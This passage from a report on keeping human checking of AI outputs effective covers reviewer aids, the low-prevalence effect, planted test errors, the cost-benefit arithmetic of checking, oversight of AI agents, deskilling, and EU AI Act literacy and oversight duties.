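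An aid's value also depends on the reviewers' skill. As raters at Google DeepMind gained practice, their unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, though this may be because some of the weaker raters left. The quotations that had helped them earlier no longer made a measurable difference, and an aid that showed the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. An employer who trains reviewers may therefore need to retest existing aids.

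None of these studies randomly gave some reviewers a course and others an aid, so they can't show which is the better purchase. A council could find out by randomly assigning its staff to get the course, the aid, both or neither. The test should use mistakes that the council's AI system has made, because an aid may easily find planted errors and still miss the ones it shares with the system. The council should also keep a separate count of the errors the aid didn't flag, since the aid is most likely to do harm there.

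## Keeping up the checking in daily work

A council that has tested a course or an aid knows how well its staff check summaries in a test. In daily work, errors may turn up in one summary in a hundred instead of one in five, and summaries may arrive faster than anyone can check them carefully. Nobody scores the checking either, so a reviewer who misses an error may never hear about it.

### References that nobody looked up

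Invented references show that daily checking can lapse even when anyone could do the check by searching for a title. Topaz and colleagues audited biomedical papers and found that one in 277 cited a nonexistent paper in early 2026, up from one in 458 in 2025 (Bove, 2026, *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*). Topaz, who develops AI for healthcare and already knew about hallucinations, began the audit after an AI tool inserted a fabricated source into one of his own papers and the journal asked about it.

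The increase doesn't prove that people check less than they used to. More authors now use AI, so more fabrications would get through even with the same amount of checking, and some of the fabricated references may not come from AI. But each one got past the authors, the peer reviewers and the editors. When Topaz and colleagues did their audit, 98.4% of the affected papers had not been retracted.

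Fabricated references are still rare enough to make checking by hand tedious. The audit covered 97 million references, or about 39 per paper. At the early 2026 rate, a person would have to look up roughly 7,500 references to find one fabrication, which would take about 125 hours at a minute each. It makes more sense for software to compare every reference with a database and for a person to examine the few that don't match.

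### Missing what rarely appears

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one (their criterion was about 1.8 standard deviations higher). Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not clearly change. Radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices. The smaller studies found larger shifts, so the true average is probably below 1.8.

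A shift like this could hide the benefit of a course. In the earlier example, the reviewer whose judgement improved caught 70% of the errors after the course, with a d′ of 1.81 and a c of 0.38. If rare errors at work raised c by 0.5, this reviewer would catch only about 51%, compared with 50% on the test before the course. The course would still have helped, because without it the same shift would have lowered the reviewer's rate from 50% to 31%. But a manager who compared the reviewer's work with the pre-course test score would see almost no gain.

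Raising the criterion, or requiring stronger evidence before flagging an output, is partly sensible when errors are rare. If a missed error is as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold (β*) rises from 4 when 20% of outputs are wrong to 99 when 1% are. The shift does harm when a missed error is far worse than a false alarm, as in cancer screening.

Feedback can make the effect stronger. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, the shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Similarly, Jones and colleagues found that students who kept learning that their AI assistant was right were more likely to accept its next false claim. Employers should therefore tell reviewers about the errors they missed, but confirming each correct output they approved may do harm.

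All of this evidence comes from searching images, so the same numbers may not apply to reading text. A reviewer who looks up every figure, however ordinary it seems, probably depends less on suspicion than someone scanning an X-ray, but could still stop following the procedure after weeks of finding nothing.

### False threats at airports

Airport screeners rarely see real threats, so airports add false ones. A method called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this makes threats appear more often, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise lack, and measures their performance on the job. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must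 take remedial training.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested the idea with students searching for letters. In the first, 102 students looked for a T among similar shapes, and only 10% of the displays contained one. Adding 50 displays with a known target to 250 ordinary ones helped students find more of the ordinary targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

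The benefit was limited to the kind of target that was added. In the second experiment, students searched for both a T and an O. When all the added targets were the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in the third experiment suggested a reason. Students looked first at shapes that resembled the more frequent added target, but they didn't inspect more of the display overall.

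Planted errors may therefore help mainly with the kinds of error people have already met, as the practice did for students in the Berlin experiments. An employer should plant every kind of error that matters, including omissions.

Becker and colleagues also tested whether students needed feedback on the added targets. Even without feedback, students found more of the letter that was added often. They found more of the less frequent letter only with feedback, and the evidence for this is weak. Feedback on planted errors is still worth giving, because reviewers can't learn from a missed error if they never find out about it.

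Added displays made up a large share of the displays in these experiments, one in six in the first and one in four in the others. An employer who planted errors in a sixth of all outputs would use up a lot of reviewers' time, but planting fewer might reduce the benefit.

Evidence from more realistic tasks is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that used threat image projection detected more threats than airports that didn't, but much of the performance data is secret. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier team tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over screening each image twice. Double screening is a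 high standard for comparison, and most workplaces don't have a second reviewer for every output.

### Planted errors in AI outputs

The closest test with AI outputs took place in a programming class. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave students a tool that suggested one line of code at a time. They didn't warn the students that some suggestions were deliberately wrong, such as an instruction to count down when the program needed to count up. They analysed the results of 55 of the students.

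Students who accepted more suggestions with a single keystroke also accepted more of the planted errors (a correlation of 0.73). Part of this correlation is built into the measure, since someone who accepts every suggestion also accepts every planted error. Rejecting the planted errors was only weakly related to how well students' finished programs worked. The study had no group without planted errors and gave students no feedback on them, so it can't show whether planting errors made anyone more careful.

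No published trial seems to have planted errors in AI outputs at a workplace and measured whether reviewers then caught more of the real ones. An employer can still use planted errors to find out how much gets through. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors in a month, their catch rate is about 60%. If they also find six real errors, there were probably about ten, and four got through:

real errors present ≈ real errors found ÷ catch rate on planted errors

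With only 20 planted errors, the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, so there might be anywhere from 8 to 15 real errors. This estimate will also be too low if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. Adding up results over several months is better than judging a reviewer on one month.

The employer also has to stop planted errors from reaching anyone who might rely on them. The software could hold each altered summary after sign-off, show the reviewer the planted error, and release the correct version. Staff should know that some summaries contain planted errors, but not which ones.

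### When a full check is worth the time

Checking everything costs time, and sometimes more time than the errors would. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works this out for a short brief containing nine financial figures. Looking up a figure takes 3 minutes, so a full check takes 27. An error that escapes costs 10 hours, or 600 minutes, to put right. If a full check catches every error, it is worthwhile when the share of drafts with an error is above:

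27 ÷ 600 = 4.5%

At an error rate of 10%, skipping the check would waste an average of 60 minutes per draft, more than twice the time checking takes. At 2%, it would waste an average of 12 minutes.

People rarely catch every error, and a check that misses some saves less. The threshold then becomes:

threshold = time to check ÷ (catch rate × cost of an escaped error)

A reviewer who catches half the errors saves only 300 minutes per wrong draft on average, so the threshold doubles to 9%. The table applies the same formula to other catch rates and to errors that waste ten times as much time.

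| Errors caught by a full check | Threshold if an escaped error costs 10 hours | Threshold if it costs 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.5% | 0.45% |
| Three quarters | 6% | 0.6% |
| Half | 9% | 0.9% |
| One third | 13.5% | 1.35% |

False alarms raise the threshold a little further. If the reviewer who catches half the errors also questions 10% of the correct drafts, and each false alarm wastes 15 minutes, the threshold is about 9.5%.

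A low catch rate therefore makes checking less worthwhile, but it is a reason to improve the check before abandoning it. Training that raised the catch rate from 50% to 75% would lower the threshold from 9% to 6%. Showing the source beside each figure could lower it by the same amount by cutting lookup time from 3 minutes to 2.

A partial check can also be worthwhile when a full one isn't. In an experiment by Lijo, reviewers who could make only one lookup caught about a third of the planted errors. A single 3-minute lookup would be worthwhile if at least about 1.6% of drafts were wrong.

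These reviewers were AI systems, not people. Lijo told a Claude model what each lookup and each missed error would cost, and let it decide how much to check. When it also had the true error rate, it almost always checked all nine figures or none, switching between the two near the 4.5% threshold.

In another test, 12 of 40 drafts contained an error, but Lijo told the model that 3% did. The model checked about seven fewer figures per draft than when it was given the true rate, and it missed 9 of the 12 errors instead of none. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped, since it still missed seven errors. In every draft with a missed error, the model had not looked at a line that would have exposed it.

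The experiment doesn't show how people would behave, but the arithmetic applies to them too. Lijo also uses it on the Boston Consulting Group experiment, where consultants with GPT-4 finished the misleading business case about 7 minutes faster but gave a wrong answer 14 percentage points more often. Using GPT-4 saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 49 minutes.

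An employer needs to know the error rate before deciding to skip checks, and can learn it only by checking. As a rule of thumb, if about 67 careful audits in a row find no errors, the employer can be 95% confident that fewer than 4.5% of drafts are wrong (3 ÷ 0.045 ≈ 67). If the audits catch only half of the errors, it takes about twice as many. The count has to start again when the model or the type of work changes.

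A reviewer who saves time by not checking a draft may also leave a colleague to deal with the mistakes months later. If managers measure only speed, they reward this, because an analyst who approves a draft after six minutes looks more productive than one who spends half an hour correcting it.

### Overseeing AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as planning, writing and testing a program, so the person in charge may see only the result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate their work. It also cites two systems that were almost equally accurate on their own but needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of the work to reach the same reliability. An agent's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much review it will need.

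*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without checking it properly. People checked less when they were in a hurry, little was at stake, or the AI had been doing well. Some had decided not to check, while others realised only afterwards that they hadn't, including one who said that an invented article "snapped me out of it". Several kept sending instructions to an AI agent without thinking about what it was producing, so a long exchange with an agent doesn't prove that the user was overseeing it carefully.

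The researchers then watched 36 people complete six programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed a test, and in two it contained an error that the test didn't reveal. The instructions explained that passing the test didn't guarantee correct code. People did three tasks, saw the results of their solutions, and then did three more. The table shows what happened in the tasks with a hidden error.

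| | First three tasks | Last three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required test | 92% | 91% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the error | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the error | 28% | 51% |

People checked about as often in both halves, but more of their later checks found the problem. Common weak checks were running the supplied example again and asking the agent to "check" its own code. Seeing their results probably helped people choose better checks, but practice could also have helped, and no group worked without seeing results. When people missed an error, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so confidence was not a reliable sign that they had caught it.

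A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second result comes from only six people, so the difference needs confirming. If it holds, planting one error a month would do little to keep a reviewer alert for the rest of the month.

### Losing the skill to check

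Reviewers may also lose the skills they need for checking if an AI system does all the work. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in three randomised trials that recruited 1,222 people, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Some solved problems with an AI assistant for about ten minutes, and others worked alone. The researchers then took the assistant away without warning and gave everyone the same final problems.

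| Trial | Solved after using AI | Solved after working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect because it excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and the assistant helped weaker participants avoid exclusion. The second trial used an unaided test at the start instead, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

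In the second trial, people who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The groups had started at about the same level, but people chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

The trials tested people only minutes after they lost the assistant, and their pay didn't depend on right answers. The trials therefore can't show whether months of AI use make an accountant worse at spotting a wrong total. The people who worked alone had also just had more practice at the same kind of problem, but reviewers who no longer do the work go without that practice too. An employer could have reviewers do some tasks without AI and compare the results over time, which would at least show whether their skills were declining.

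### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act used to require organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that this requirement didn't suit every organisation and was a particular burden on smaller ones. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy instead. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

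Under the new Article 4, as quoted by 9am.works, organisations need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, said in guidance written before the change (*AI literacy*) that the Act required no certificates but that organisations should document what they had done.

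A stricter duty covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 26(2) requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give those people the necessary support (reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*). The 2026 amendment kept this duty but postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

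Neither Article 4 nor Article 26(2) requires an employer to prove that training works. An employer could meet the literacy duty in Article 4 with a course that never improved anyone's checking, because the article requires measures rather than results. Article 26(2) requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent, but it sets no catch rate and prescribes no test. A record of how many planted errors they caught would be better evidence of their competence than a list of who attended the training.
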